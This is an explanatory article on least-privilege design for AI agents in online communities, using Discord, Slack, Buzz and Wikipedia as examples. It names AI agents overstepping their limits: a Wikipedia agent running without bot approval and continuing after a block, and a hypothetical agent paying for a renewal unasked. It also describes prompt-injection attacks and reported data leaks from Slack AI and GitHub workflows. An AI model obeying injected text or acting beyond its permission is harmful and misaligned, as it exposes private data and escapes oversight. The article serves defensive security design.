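# Least-privilege access for AI agents in online communities

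## How online communities grant access to people and programs

Least-privilege access is a computer security rule that a person or program should hold only the permissions its task needs, and only for as long as the task needs them. The rule is now useful in online communities because chat servers, team workspaces and forums have AI agents among their members. An AI agent is a program that runs on a language model and takes actions over several steps, such as reading a channel, looking something up on another service and posting a reply. It acts through an account, as people do, and somebody has to decide what that account may do.

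An invented community can illustrate these choices. Its 2,000 members read scientific papers together. All of them can use its public channels, which include *general*, for conversation, and *papers*, where members post papers they think worth reading. The staff, six volunteers, have a private channel and keep a member list with everyone's email address. One of the volunteers set up an AI agent, the summariser, whose only job is to post a short summary below each paper that someone posts in *papers*. That volunteer is the agent's operator, the person responsible for what it does.

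### The parts of a community

The community owner is the person or body with final control, able to delete the community, transfer it to someone else and appoint administrators. On the chat platform Discord, where a community is called a "server", ownership is separate from the permission system. Discord tells server creators that they don't need to assign themselves permissions because they always have access to everything. Administrators have nearly as much access. Discord's Administrator permission includes every other permission and overrides the settings of individual channels, so administrators can enter channels that are closed to ordinary members.

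A permission is one action, or one kind of data, that the platform lets an account use. Reading a certain channel is a permission, and so is deleting other people's messages. Assigning permissions person by person would be tedious with 2,000 members, so platforms bundle them into roles, which are named sets of permissions that staff can give to any number of accounts. A new Discord server starts with a single role, *@everyone*, which applies to every account in the server, including those of programs. If the summariser joins and nobody gives it a role, it can still do whatever *@everyone* allows.

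A community is divided into channels, each with its own list of who may read and post. The audience of an agent's post is everyone who can read it. The same summary has an audience of 2,000 in the *papers* channel and six in the staff channel, plus any programs that can read there.

The member list records who belongs to a community. It may show anything from a bare name to a profile with contact details, depending on the platform and the community. According to Slack, a platform for team workspaces, an outside program may be able to see member profiles as well as channel names, messages and files.

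Where a person logs in, a program presents a token, a secret string that lets whoever holds it act as a given account. A token may also have a scope, which limits what the holder can do with it. Slack relies heavily on scopes. Its *channels:history scope*, for example, lets an app view messages in public channels, but only in channels where someone has added the app. Older Slack apps may still request a single scope named "bot", which can give access to a wide range of information and actions, while newer apps request narrower ones.

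Discord's *OAuth2* describes two relevant kinds of token. When a user authorizes an app, the app receives an access token that lets it make requests on the user's behalf, within the scopes it requested. The token in Discord's example expires after seven days. A bot token belongs to a bot user, a separate type of account for automation, and gives access to most of Discord's API (the interface through which programs send requests) without an access token. A bot is therefore limited mainly by what its account may do in each server. Someone with the right permissions in the server must add the bot, through a link that can list the permissions the bot requests.

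### How Discord checks a request

Suppose the reading community runs on Discord and the summariser tries to post in *papers*. Discord has to identify the account and check what it may do, both in general and in this channel.

According to Discord's *API Reference*, each request includes a header named "Authorization", which contains the token's type and the token itself. Discord can tell from the token which account is making the request, but the header has no place to give the reason for it.

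Discord's *Permissions* sets out the fixed order of the other two steps in a few lines of code. If the account belongs to the server's owner, it has every permission. Otherwise, Discord starts with the permissions of *@everyone* and adds those of every other role the account has. If these include Administrator, the account has every permission. Roles can only add permissions at this stage, so giving the summariser a role with very few permissions does not restrict it to less than *@everyone* can do. This is easy to miss when a role has a name like "read-only bot".

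Discord removes permissions at the channel level. Each channel can have overwrites, which allow or deny a permission there. Discord applies the overwrites for *@everyone* first, then those for the account's other roles, and last those for the individual account. Within each group, it applies denials before allowances, so an allowance overrides a denial in the same group. For example, if one of a member's two roles denies permission to view a channel and the other allows it, the member can see the channel, whichever role ranks higher.

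Discord stores a set of permissions as one number in which each permission has its own binary digit. View Channel is worth 1,024 and Send Messages 2,048, so a set containing only those two has the value 3,072. Suppose *@everyone* has both permissions across the server and the summariser's own role adds none. In the *general* channel, an overwrite denies that role Send Messages. In the staff channel, one overwrite denies *@everyone* View Channel and another gives it back to the staff.

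| Channel | Server-wide total | Overwrite that affects the summariser | Total in the channel | What the summariser can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *general* | 3,072 | Its role loses Send Messages | 1,024 | Read |
| *papers* | 3,072 | None | 3,072 | Read and post |
| staff | 3,072 | *@everyone* loses View Channel | 2,048 | Nothing |

The 2,048 in the last row means that the summariser still has Send Messages in the staff channel. Discord ignores that permission, on the reasoning that an account should not post in a channel it cannot read. For a staff member, the overwrite for the staff role then adds 1,024 back, which returns the total to 3,072. If the operator had ticked Administrator when adding the summariser, none of these overwrites would have affected it.

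Because these settings interact, a role's permission list is a poor guide to what an account can do in a particular channel. Discord's *Server and Channel Management* points out that a bot may have wide permissions across a server and few in one channel, or the reverse. A program can request a member's permissions in a channel from Discord, with roles and overwrites already applied.

### Scripted bots and AI agents

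Discord had bots long before it had AI agents. According to Discord, a bot appears in a server as a user with an "APP" tag, responds to events and performs actions through the API. An AI agent can use the same kind of account and go through the same permission check, so the two look alike from outside. They differ in how the program chooses its next request.

An older kind of summariser runs a script. When a link appears in *papers*, the script opens the page, copies the first hundred words of the abstract and posts them as a reply. A member can influence which words it posts by choosing the link, but the steps stay the same. Although scripts can have bugs, which people do exploit, someone who reads the code can list every kind of request that its author meant it to make.

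The AI summariser has a goal and some tools. It reads the new message, opens the paper and decides what to do next. If the abstract is vague, it may turn to the results section. If a member replies to ask whether an earlier paper found the opposite, it may look for that paper. Slack distinguishes agents from bots in the same way. Both may read messages, post updates and join channels, but agents can also make multi-step decisions towards goals that a user or an administrator defines. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes the mechanism as an AI model that calls tools in a loop until it has completed a task given in ordinary language.

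Much of the text that steers this loop comes from people other than the operator, including the members who write the messages in *papers* and the strangers who wrote the papers.

Christodorescu and colleagues compare this with apps on a phone. The developer of an Android app picks permissions from a set list and shows them to the user at installation, and an analyst can check the app's code to see whether its stated purpose requires them. An agent has no such fixed code, and the permissions it needs depend on its task, which can change with each request. In their example, a user asks an agent that works in a web browser to comment on issue 745 on GitLab, a site where programmers keep code and discuss problems with it. The agent needs to open one page and write in one box. When the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs a different set of permissions.

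The same flexibility makes prompt injection possible, where an agent follows instructions contained in text it was only supposed to read. For example, the last page of a paper might contain a line, in white type on a white background, that tells any AI reader to post a certain link, and the summariser might post it. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) relates this to an old problem in computing, that programs and data are stored in the same memory and one can be mistaken for the other. The distinction is even less clear with language models, because the text an agent reads as material also drives its planning.

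An agent can change its task because of something it reads without having been the target of an injection. For example, an agent that sets out to summarise one GitLab issue may find that it depends on another and summarise both, which the user would probably welcome. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish such changes from injections by where the new instruction came from and how large a change it makes. They add that current agents have difficulty establishing where an instruction came from. Discord's check cannot distinguish the two cases, because the request arrives with the same token in both.

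### Least privilege, permissions and reach

The usual source for least privilege is *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, two computer scientists at MIT. Its first part, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, lists eight design principles. The sixth, least privilege, is that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their first reason is that this limits the damage from an accident or an error. It also leaves fewer privileged programs to interact in unintended ways, and fewer to audit when someone suspects misuse. They compare the rule to the military's "need-to-know" practice. Another of the eight, complete mediation, requires a check on every access to every object, as Discord's sequence of steps does for channels.

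"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" uses an airline as its first example. A reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for people whose names he can supply. A boarding agent can also print the list of everyone booked on the flights he handles. The airline might want to keep that list from the reservation agent so that the right level of management reviews any police request for it. This restriction makes sense even if the reservation agent is honest and careful, because he doesn't need the list for his work and someone else is responsible for deciding whether to release it.

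The 1975 wording has no explicit time limit, but Zhang and colleagues include one when they restate the principle for AI agents. They say an agent that needs extra rights for an action should give them up as soon as the action is over. The summariser's job is to read one channel and post in it, which doesn't involve the staff channel or the member list.

"Privileges" can mean either permission or authority, a distinction Miller and Shapiro drew in their 2003 access-control paper, *Paradigm Regained*. Permission covers what a program may do to the things it can access directly. Authority, or more plainly "reach", covers every effect the program can bring about, including through other programs.

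A bot can obtain information that its permissions do not let it read directly. The summariser cannot read the staff channel, but suppose the staff add a helpdesk assistant that can read every channel and answers anyone's questions. The summariser asks in *papers* what the staff said yesterday, and the assistant replies with a digest of the private discussion. The summariser's permissions have not changed and every request passed Discord's check, but the summariser can now get the contents of the staff channel. The assistant has also shown them to an audience of 2,000.

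An account can also extend its access if it has the power to change permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether there is any way that a user named O'Hara could access file X. Checking the file's access list isn't enough, they say, because O'Hara may be able to edit the list, or edit the rule about who may edit the list, and so on upwards. Likewise, an account that can manage roles in a community may be able to gain access that its current roles don't give it.

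Miller and Shapiro hold that finding out who has permission to contact whom sets an outer limit on reach. Tracing these permissions can reliably show that something is out of reach, but otherwise shows only that it may be within reach. A firmer answer requires knowing how the programs along the path behave. For the scripted bot, that means reading its code. An agent's behaviour is harder to predict because it depends partly on messages that nobody has written yet.

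Miller and Shapiro find it unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder meant least permission or least authority, and they consider the difference enormous. An owner who reads the rule as least permission can satisfy it using only the summariser's role settings, but one who reads it as least authority also has to know about the helpdesk assistant.

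## The argument for giving an AI agent fewer permissions than a trusted person

The summariser's operator is one of the six staff, who can read the staff channel and look up any member's email address. It might seem natural to give the agent the same access, since it works for someone the community already trusts. The argument against this doesn't depend on the agent being malicious or badly built. It has three premises and a conclusion:

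1. The agent reads text from people its operator does not control.
2. It cannot reliably tell material to work on from instructions to follow.
3. Once someone has misled it, it can do anything within its reach.
4. Therefore, limiting its reach limits the damage, even when the misleading succeeds.

### Text from people the operator does not control

Two thousand members can put text in front of the summariser, and so can anyone whose paper they link to, who may never have heard of the community. Agents that work in code repositories (shared stores where programmers keep a project's code) are in a similar position. *GitInject* (2026) lists what they have to read: proposed changes from outside contributors, problem reports from anonymous users, comments in other people's code, and web pages.

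Some people already try to exploit this. Microsoft (2026) observed injection attempts in public repositories that used AI agents from several vendors. In one, the attacker put the instructions in an HTML comment, which a model reading the raw text can see but a person viewing the page in a browser can't. These observations don't show how often such attempts succeed.

The premise is weaker for some agents, such as one that reads only the staff channel and gets most of its text from six known people. But a volunteer may still paste a member's complaint or a web page into that channel, and the agent then reads a stranger's words in a trusted person's message.

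### Material and instructions

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", explains why a model has trouble separating its operator's instructions from commands in the material it reads. Both reach the model as a single stream of text. An operator can tell the model to ignore commands in the papers it reads, which makes it less likely to obey them. But there are endless ways to phrase a command, and the same model may respond differently to the same text at different times.

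The word "reliably" matters in this premise because a model may well resist most attempts. Willison is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security. Christodorescu and colleagues similarly argue that if a model correctly denies unauthorized access 99% of the time, attackers can exploit the remaining 1%. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

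Real attempts aren't independent. Staff might ban the attacker after the third try, or the attacker might learn from each refusal and succeed more often than the calculation suggests. The success rate on a fixed list of attacks can therefore be a poor estimate of the owner's actual risk. Christodorescu and colleagues warn that defences which rely on the model to recognise malicious instructions can be brittle when attackers adapt to them.

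### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority for someone who lacks that authority. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, in a directory called SYSX. The compiler recorded statistics in a file there, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to files in that directory, which also held the billing records. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system confirmed that the compiler could write there and let it overwrite the records.

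Hardy rejects the idea that the compiler should have checked the file name. Refusing every file in SYSX could block users with a legitimate reason to write there, and a special rule for the billing file would leave the other sensitive files exposed. He attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, Tymshare and the user, with no way to specify which one it was using. His remedy is a "capability", a reference that both identifies a file and authorizes its holder to write to it. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and had none for the billing records.

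The helpdesk assistant that repeated the staff's discussion in *papers* was a confused deputy, because it used its own access on behalf of the summariser. Discord's check passed, as Tymshare's had, because it was based on the permissions of the program making the request.

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, call agents confused deputies "by construction" because the instructions they act on may be adversarial or contaminated. In the original confused deputy case, a Tymshare user could misdirect a compiler only by choosing a file, but someone who misdirects an agent can try to use any of its tools, in any order.

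A misled agent won't necessarily do the worst thing it can. It may refuse a step or fail partway through a long series of them. But the operator can't know in advance where it will stop, so it is safer to assume that it could do everything its permissions allow. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) suggests also considering the most consequential outcome an agent can complete before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. For example, if a volunteer has to approve every ban, a misled moderation agent could propose 500 bans but couldn't complete any of them on its own.

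### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

An attacker can steal data through an agent only if the agent can read private data, is exposed to text the attacker can control, and has a way to send the data out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". The attacker can use the text to tell the agent what to fetch and where to send it.

The summariser reads untrusted text all day, and its posts reach 2,000 people. It can also send data out when it opens a member's link to read a paper, because a web address can carry information to whoever runs the site. Willison counts any web request as a possible outlet, including one that loads an image, as well as any link the agent shows to a user. Removing the summariser's permission to post would therefore leave other ways for data to get out. Removing its access to private data is much easier, because it doesn't need any.

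Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's combination into a design rule and widens it. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs
- it can access sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate externally

If a task needs all three, the agent shouldn't act autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or another reliable check has to be in place. Meta's rule includes access to sensitive systems and the ability to make changes, so it also covers an agent that someone tricks into deleting a channel, even though no data leaves the community.

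| Agent | Untrustworthy inputs | Private data or sensitive systems | Changes or external communication | Within the Rule of Two? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser with access to *papers* only | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Summariser that can also question the helpdesk assistant | Yes | Yes, through the assistant | Yes | No |
| Summariser with the Administrator permission | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

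Suppose the staff want the summariser to consult the member list so that it can alert people who work on a paper's subject. It would then have all three properties. The operator could follow Meta's treatment of an email assistant and let the summariser read only papers from sources the staff trust, or have a volunteer check each alert before it goes out. Otherwise, the operator could withhold the member list. Meta also allows an agent to change configuration during a session. For example, it might browse the web without access to private data, then gain access to internal systems while permanently losing its ability to communicate.

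An agent can satisfy the Rule of Two and still have permissions it doesn't need. For example, the summariser could be allowed to notify all 2,000 members without gaining access to any private data. Meta calls its rule a supplement to least privilege, not a substitute for it. It also warns that the rule doesn't address an agent's ordinary mistakes or false statements, and that a person who approves actions may click through warnings without reading them.

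### Leaks from Slack AI and GitHub Agentic Workflows

Slack AI answers members' questions about their workspace. Willison's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection* (2024) reports that it searched uploaded documents as well as the public and private data that the person asking could access. In August 2024, the security firm PromptArmor described in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* how an attacker with an account in the workspace could use Slack AI to obtain material from a private channel without belonging to it.

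The attacker left instructions in a public channel. When a member asked Slack AI about something stored in a private channel, such as a secret key for another service, the search could also bring up the attacker's message. Slack AI might then follow the instructions and show the member a link that, if clicked, would send the key to the attacker's server.

Dark Reading's *Slack Patches AI Bug That Let Attackers Steal Data From Private Channels* (2024) reports that PromptArmor told Slack about the flaw on 14 August. After about a week of discussion, Slack replied that this was "intended behavior". It then announced a patch for a scenario in which someone with an account in the workspace could phish users for certain data under "very limited and specific circumstances". Slack said it had no evidence of unauthorized access to customer data.

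Slack AI needed access only to private data that the member could already read. The member was entitled to the key and had asked for it. An operator who gives an agent exactly the same permissions as a trusted person can still expose that person's data, because someone else may have written part of the text that steers the agent.

GitHub Agentic Workflows lets programmers write plain-language instructions that an AI agent carries out when something happens in a repository. *GitLost* (Levi, July 2026) described an attack on a workflow that started when someone was assigned an issue (a posted report or request). The agent could read the issue, comment on it, and read the organization's other repositories, including private ones.

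Levi's team at Noma Security opened an issue in a public repository that looked like a routine request from a sales executive. After an automatic process assigned the issue, the agent fetched a file from a private repository and posted its contents in a public comment. GitHub had guardrails against this, but Levi got past them with a small change of wording. An attacker would not have needed programming skill or a login for the private repository. Noma sells access controls for agents, so it has a commercial interest in such findings, but it published the issue and a record of the workflow's run, which others can inspect.

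Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) blames the workflow's settings, while The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports the researchers' view that no code fix is possible. The two views are compatible, because there may be no way to ensure that the model never follows a stranger's instructions, but whoever configures the workflow can decide whether it reads private repositories. Noma's own recommendations, as IT Magazine's *GitLost* lists them, include minimum permissions and limits on what an agent may post publicly.

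GitHub has since made the feature generally available. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) describes read-only defaults and separate jobs for anything that writes, but adds that these protections depend on how each team configures its workflow. Read-only access can also be riskier than it sounds. In Levi's test, the permission the agent needed least was a read permission.

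The two leaks need different remedies. An agent that replies to public issues can often work without access to private repositories, but Slack AI would lose much of its purpose if it couldn't search a member's private channels. Willison observes that vendors usually fix such flaws by blocking the route by which data gets out.

### What a smaller reach is worth

Iyer and Babu tested a program that withholds an agent's high-risk tools unless the task requires them and a trusted source has confirmed a necessary fact, such as the recipient. An agent asked to summarise an email, for example, does not need to send, forward or delete anything. On their own controlled benchmark, this method eliminated the high-risk actions that the injections were meant to cause, and the agents still completed tasks that legitimately required those tools. Tests with seven language models showed the same pattern.

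Part of this result is true by design, since an agent can't call a tool that the platform withholds. The finding that the tasks still got done is more informative, although it comes from a preprint and an artificial test. The protection collapsed when an injection could forge the confirmation. The method also doesn't prevent an agent from misusing a tool it was legitimately given, or from doing harm with tools that look low-risk.

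Real attacks also suggest that least privilege has limits. Christodorescu and colleagues examined eleven attacks and listed least privilege as a violated principle in fewer than half. They much more often cited secure information flow, which restricts where data may go after a program has read it. A misled summariser with access to one channel could still post a harmful link to 2,000 people. The section "What narrow permissions prevent and what they do not" covers a two-week study of agents on Discord that bears on how much harm of this kind remains.

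A rough way to value a limit is to calculate expected loss:

expected loss = chance of a failure × damage within reach

The numbers below are invented. They assume that an administrator-level agent and a one-channel agent read the same papers and are equally likely to be misled during a year. Damage is measured in volunteer hours. For the administrator-level agent, this includes rebuilding deleted channels, readmitting banned members and dealing with leaks from the staff channel. For the one-channel agent, it means removing bad posts and warning people about them.

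| | Administrator-level agent | One-channel agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a failure in a year | 5% | 5% |
| Damage within reach | 2,000 hours | 10 hours |
| Expected loss | 100 hours | 0.5 hours |

The calculation treats every failure as the worst one possible, so its result is an upper limit. The difference between the agents would shrink if most failures were small, but attackers have more reason to target an administrator, which would make the chances of failure unequal and the difference larger. Hours are also a poor measure of losses that work can't repair, such as the disclosure of 2,000 private email addresses. OpenAI points out that a disclosure can't always be undone.

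### Will better models make limits unnecessary?

A better model would reduce the chance of a failure. If it cut that chance from 5% to 0.5% a year, the administrator-level agent's expected loss would fall from 100 hours to 10, still twenty times the expected loss from a one-channel agent running on the old model. To match the one-channel agent, the better model would have to be misled only once in 4,000 years, which is 200 times less often than the invented 5% rate.

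The objection has some force, because limits prevent less harm as models improve. A community may eventually find that the usefulness it loses (discussed in "Temporary permissions and enforcement outside the model") outweighs the harm the limits prevent. Meta presents the Rule of Two as a measure to use until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

Knowing when that period has ended is difficult. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that nobody can prove a language model will always enforce a policy correctly, and they suspect that provable defences that rely on one may be impossible. Prompt injection is also only one way an agent can go wrong. Even OpenAI, which has good reason to believe in better models, advises companies to use controls that remain effective when an agent is mistaken or misaligned (pursuing aims its operator didn't intend).

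### Are people just as easy to deceive?

People with broad access also fall for tricks. Suppose a human administrator is exactly as easy to mislead as the agent. The community needs at least one administrator, so it must accept an expected loss of 100 hours a year from that person. Giving the summariser the same access would add another 100 hours, even though its job requires access to only one channel. If people are this easy to deceive, that is a reason to reduce their access as well. The airline in Saltzer and Schroeder's example did this when it withheld the passenger list from an honest reservation agent.

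An AI agent and a trusted person may also not pose equal risks. OpenAI compares how an employee, a conventional program and an AI agent might each handle a subscription that is about to lapse while processing invoices. The employee recognises that renewing it would be a new commitment and asks someone. The conventional program stops because its rules don't cover the case. The agent may infer that renewal would help with its task and try to pay. The example is hypothetical and doesn't measure how often this happens, and a careless employee might pay too, but it describes a mistake that an agent could make without being deceived.

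The summariser is also easier to reach than a volunteer. It opens every paper that anyone posts, at any hour, and reads text that people can't see. A volunteer who received the same strange request fifty times would probably mention it to the other staff, but if the summariser starts afresh with each paper, it has no record of earlier requests.

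## An agent's own account, its admission and its removal

To give the summariser less access than a volunteer, its operator needs an account to attach the limits to. The summariser could use the operator's own login, share an account with the community's other programs, or have its own account. The choice affects how narrow its permissions can be, what staff can learn from the log when something goes wrong, and what else stops working when they remove the summariser.

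### Borrowed, shared and own accounts

If the summariser used the operator's login, it could do everything the operator can, and staff couldn't remove any of that access without also removing it from the operator. Its posts would also carry the operator's name, so if a strange link appeared in *papers*, nobody could tell from the log whether a volunteer or a program had posted it. Discord doesn't allow programs to run ordinary user accounts, but some other services do.

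When an agent uses a volunteer's account, closing the account to stop the agent also locks out the volunteer. If the volunteer leaves and staff close the account, the agent's summaries stop too. An agent with its own access token to the volunteer's account is easier to stop, because the volunteer can revoke the token and keep the login.

In *Buzz made me rethink how teams use agents*, Derek Ross describes how a colleague's agent filed bug reports for the whole team at Soapbox, the open-source software group where he works, all under her name. Ross used it for a while but never felt comfortable submitting reports as someone else, so he built his own agent. He still thinks a borrowed login suits a personal tool, such as a programmer's coding agent, because everyone knows who is responsible for the work. That is fair when one person directs the agent and reviews its output, but the summariser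 posts to 2,000 people at hours when its operator is asleep.

Soapbox's first agent, Quilly, had the opposite problem. The whole team talked to it in a group chat and shared its credentials, memory and configuration. Ross writes that when Quilly did something, nobody could say which person was behind it.

An account that several programs share makes the log just as vague and widens each program's access. Suppose the summariser, the helpdesk assistant and a program that emails new members all run through an account named *community-bot*. The account needs the *papers* channel for the summariser, the staff channel for the assistant and the member list for the emails. Each program therefore has more access than it needs, even though the account as a whole does not. Someone who misleads the summariser can try to use all three. Revoking the account's token stops every program, so staff may hesitate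 to do it when only one is causing problems.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) would require every agent to have exactly one identifier of its own. It calls fixed API keys an antipattern, partly because they don't show who is using them. It is a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, so nobody has to follow it yet.

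With its own account, the summariser can have access to only *papers*, and staff can remove it without disturbing anyone. But several agents can share one account. OpenClaw, a system for running agents, can connect a single bot account to many rooms and send each room's messages to a different agent. Members would see the same name in every room. OpenClaw also supports a separate account for each agent, so the operator decides whether agents share one.

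| | Borrowed login | Shared service account | Own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access in the community | Everything the person can do | Everything any of its programs needs | Whatever staff grant this agent |
| Name in the log | The person's | The shared account's | The agent's |
| What removal breaks | The person's access, unless the agent has a separate token | Every other program on the account | The agent's own work and anything that relies on it |

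### How an agent joins Buzz

In July 2026, the payments company Block released Buzz, a workspace for people and AI agents. According to Block's *Introducing Buzz* (2026), every participant has a key pair that belongs to them, not the platform. Participants sign messages with the private key, and anyone can check the signatures with the public key, which also serves as the participant's identity. This design comes from Nostr, an open protocol for signed messages. Buzz's central server is called a relay.

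Block's *Buzz!* criticises the habit of giving agents a person's credentials, which it calls "letting bots play dress-up as us". In Buzz, the operator (the agent's "owner" in Block's terms) signs a limited authorization. The agent then signs its messages with its own key, so the operator and agent can be told apart in the log.

OpenClaw sets out several steps for admitting its own agents. The operator creates a key pair and gives the public key to someone with authority over the workspace. On a closed relay, that person adds the key to the relay's member list, which lets the agent connect. Someone who runs a room (OpenClaw's word for a channel) then adds the agent there with the Bot role. Being on the member list doesn't give an agent that role in any room.

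When the agent connects, the relay sends a random challenge, which the agent signs to prove that it holds the private key. The relay can then look up what this key may access.

On at least one live Buzz relay, a bot can read and write because it is on the member list. Channel roles there, including Bot, mostly label the kind of participant, whereas Discord roles carry permissions. One developer on that relay also needed a signed attestation from the community owner before his agent could get in, a mechanism described in "Owner keys, tokens and other secrets".

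OpenClaw treats the Bot role much more strictly. It skips any room where its agent lacks the role, and cancels a task if the agent loses the role partway through. But OpenClaw's own software enforces these rules. In *Buzz*, a developer's walkthrough of the system, Flavio Copes adds an agent to a channel as an ordinary "member", and the agent starts receiving the channel's messages. A community owner who uses the Bot role to restrict agents therefore depends on whatever software the operator chose.

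### Is membership a narrow enough limit?

Block's introduction to Buzz on the code-sharing site GitHub describes agents as "Scoped by identity, not by permission flags". The idea is to limit an agent's access as one would a colleague's, by deciding which rooms it belongs to. Copes gives the example of a code-review agent that belongs to two project channels and can see only those.

According to Copes, the relay checks an agent's access when the agent subscribes to a channel, and again before it delivers each new message. If staff remove the agent while it's connected, it stops receiving messages through the old subscription. Search results go through an access check too. Channel membership can therefore be a good least-privilege control for reading. A summariser that belongs only to *papers* can't read a private staff channel, however someone words a prompt injection.

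Membership limits actions much less precisely, because by itself it doesn't separate reading from posting, or posting from deleting. Block wants agents to be able to do nearly everything people can, including creating channels and directing other agents. Block's *Sprout Architecture* (April 2026) describes a system so similar to Buzz that Sprout is probably Buzz's earlier name. The document lists 43 tools for agents, including some that delete channels, add and remove channel members, or create automated workflows. The summariser needs to read messages and post replies.

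The April document calls channel membership "the only gate", but it also describes role checks for adding or removing channel members and fourteen scopes, with separate ones for reading messages, writing messages and administering channels. An agent that logged in with only its key, which Block allowed for development and open relays, still received all fourteen scopes, including the administrative ones.

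Copes describes a later version in which posting a message and updating a profile still require different scopes. Block's release announcement also mentions "defined permissions" for agents. The phrase on GitHub thus fits how Block wants people to think about agents better than it fits the software, which does check permission flags. But those flags may not restrict every agent. Copes and OpenClaw both connect agents with a private key, and if a key alone still grants every scope, the flags wouldn't restrict those agents at all. The safest course for an owner is to log in with the agent's key and try the things the agent shouldn't be able to do.

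OpenFGA's *Modeling Agents as Principals* describes a way to keep agents as members while granting some permissions separately from membership. OpenFGA is an open-source system for defining permissions. In its example, an agent named *triage-bot* belongs to one project, so it can read the project's issues but can't edit or delete them. Assigning it a single issue lets it edit that issue. Making it a member of the whole organization would let it read every project.

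OpenFGA recommends making an agent a member of a project rather than of the organization. It treats the lasting permissions that come with membership as an outer limit, and suggests narrower permissions for each task within that limit. I find this more convincing than choosing between identity and permission flags, because a community needs to know which agent is asking before it can decide what that agent may do.

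Neither approach covers what the agent does elsewhere. OpenClaw warns that its Buzz settings control who can start an agent but don't limit what the agent does with its other tools once it has accepted a message.

### Wikipedia's approval process for bots

Wikipedia has long approved bots for specific tasks. On the English-language site, an operator who wants to run a bot creates a separate account for it and files a public request. In the request, the operator explains what the bot will do, how it works and how often it will edit. Other editors can question whether the task is useful or wanted.

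If the request looks reasonable, a member of the Bot Approvals Group, a small team of experienced volunteers, can authorize a trial of perhaps 50 edits. Editors inspect the results. If they are satisfied, the group approves the task and the account receives a bot flag, which marks its edits as automated. Approval covers the stated task, so the operator may fix bugs but usually needs to file another request for a completely new task. The group can withdraw approval later, and an administrator can block a bot that malfunctions.

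The reading community could do something similar. The operator might ask permission for the summariser to "post one summary of up to 150 words below each new paper in *papers*". Staff could check its first twenty summaries against the papers before admitting it. If the operator later wanted it to welcome new members, the operator would need to make a new request.

Staff learn less from a trial of an AI agent than from a trial of a scripted bot, because the bot's later edits come from the same code as its trial edits. An agent may summarise twenty ordinary papers well and then obey an injected instruction in the next one. Staff should include a few papers with hidden instructions in the trial, though an agent that passes may still obey such instructions later.

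Wikipedia's software also doesn't confine a bot to its approved task. A bot approved to fix broken links could still rewrite a biography, and editors would have to notice the change in its public list of edits and stop the bot. This works because many people watch those lists. A community with six volunteers would do better to also limit a bot's permissions to its approved task.

### An unapproved agent on Wikipedia

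In early March 2026, Wikipedia editors identified an account named TomWikiAssist as an AI agent. It had written several articles, including ones on Constitutional AI and scalable oversight, according to 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that the agent had added a notice to its user page, without being asked, that an AI agent operated the account.

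Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the I'm Being Censored Playbook After Getting Banned* reports that editors blocked the account indefinitely because it was running bot scripts without approval, which the notice didn't replace. On its blog, the agent conceded that it hadn't applied for approval and called the block fair, but it also objected to how editors had treated it.

The agent could still take part after it was blocked indefinitely. The Wikipedian explains that blocked accounts can usually still edit their own talk pages. Before the block, one editor had posted a string of characters that triggers a safety feature in Claude, a family of AI models, and the agent went quiet. Less than a week later, the editor who had blocked it asked the agent what it had been for, and it answered the next day. The block had restricted only the account, and the program was still running on somebody's computer.

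Wikipedia's editors have since adopted a stronger guideline on AI-written text. According to Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, the earlier guideline prohibited only using AI to generate new articles from scratch. The new one lets editors use a language model to suggest refinements to their own writing if a person reviews the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. An agent that writes articles by itself can do very little under this guideline. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed it, worried that an agent can "run wild 24 hours per day".

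Lebleu had also blocked TomWikiAssist. ForkLog reports the view that editors were lucky this agent operated openly, because others have reason to hide. An approval process can't assess an agent whose operator never applies, so a community also needs people who notice unusual accounts and ask about them.

### A named sponsor and a visible label

Every agent needs a sponsor, a named person who asks for its admission and answers for what it does. The sponsor will usually be the operator. Members need someone to complain to, and staff need someone who can stop the program itself, which they can't do from inside the community. The staff as a group would make a poor sponsor for the summariser, because each volunteer may assume that another is looking after it.

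The live Buzz relay mentioned above records who requested each agent's admission and doesn't admit an agent without a requester. Block ties agents to their operators more tightly, so an agent can't reconnect once its operator has been removed from Buzz. This prevents abandoned agents, but it also means that the summariser would disappear when its volunteer left unless another volunteer took it over first. A Discord bot can stay in a server after the person who added it has left, so staff there have to keep track of this themselves.

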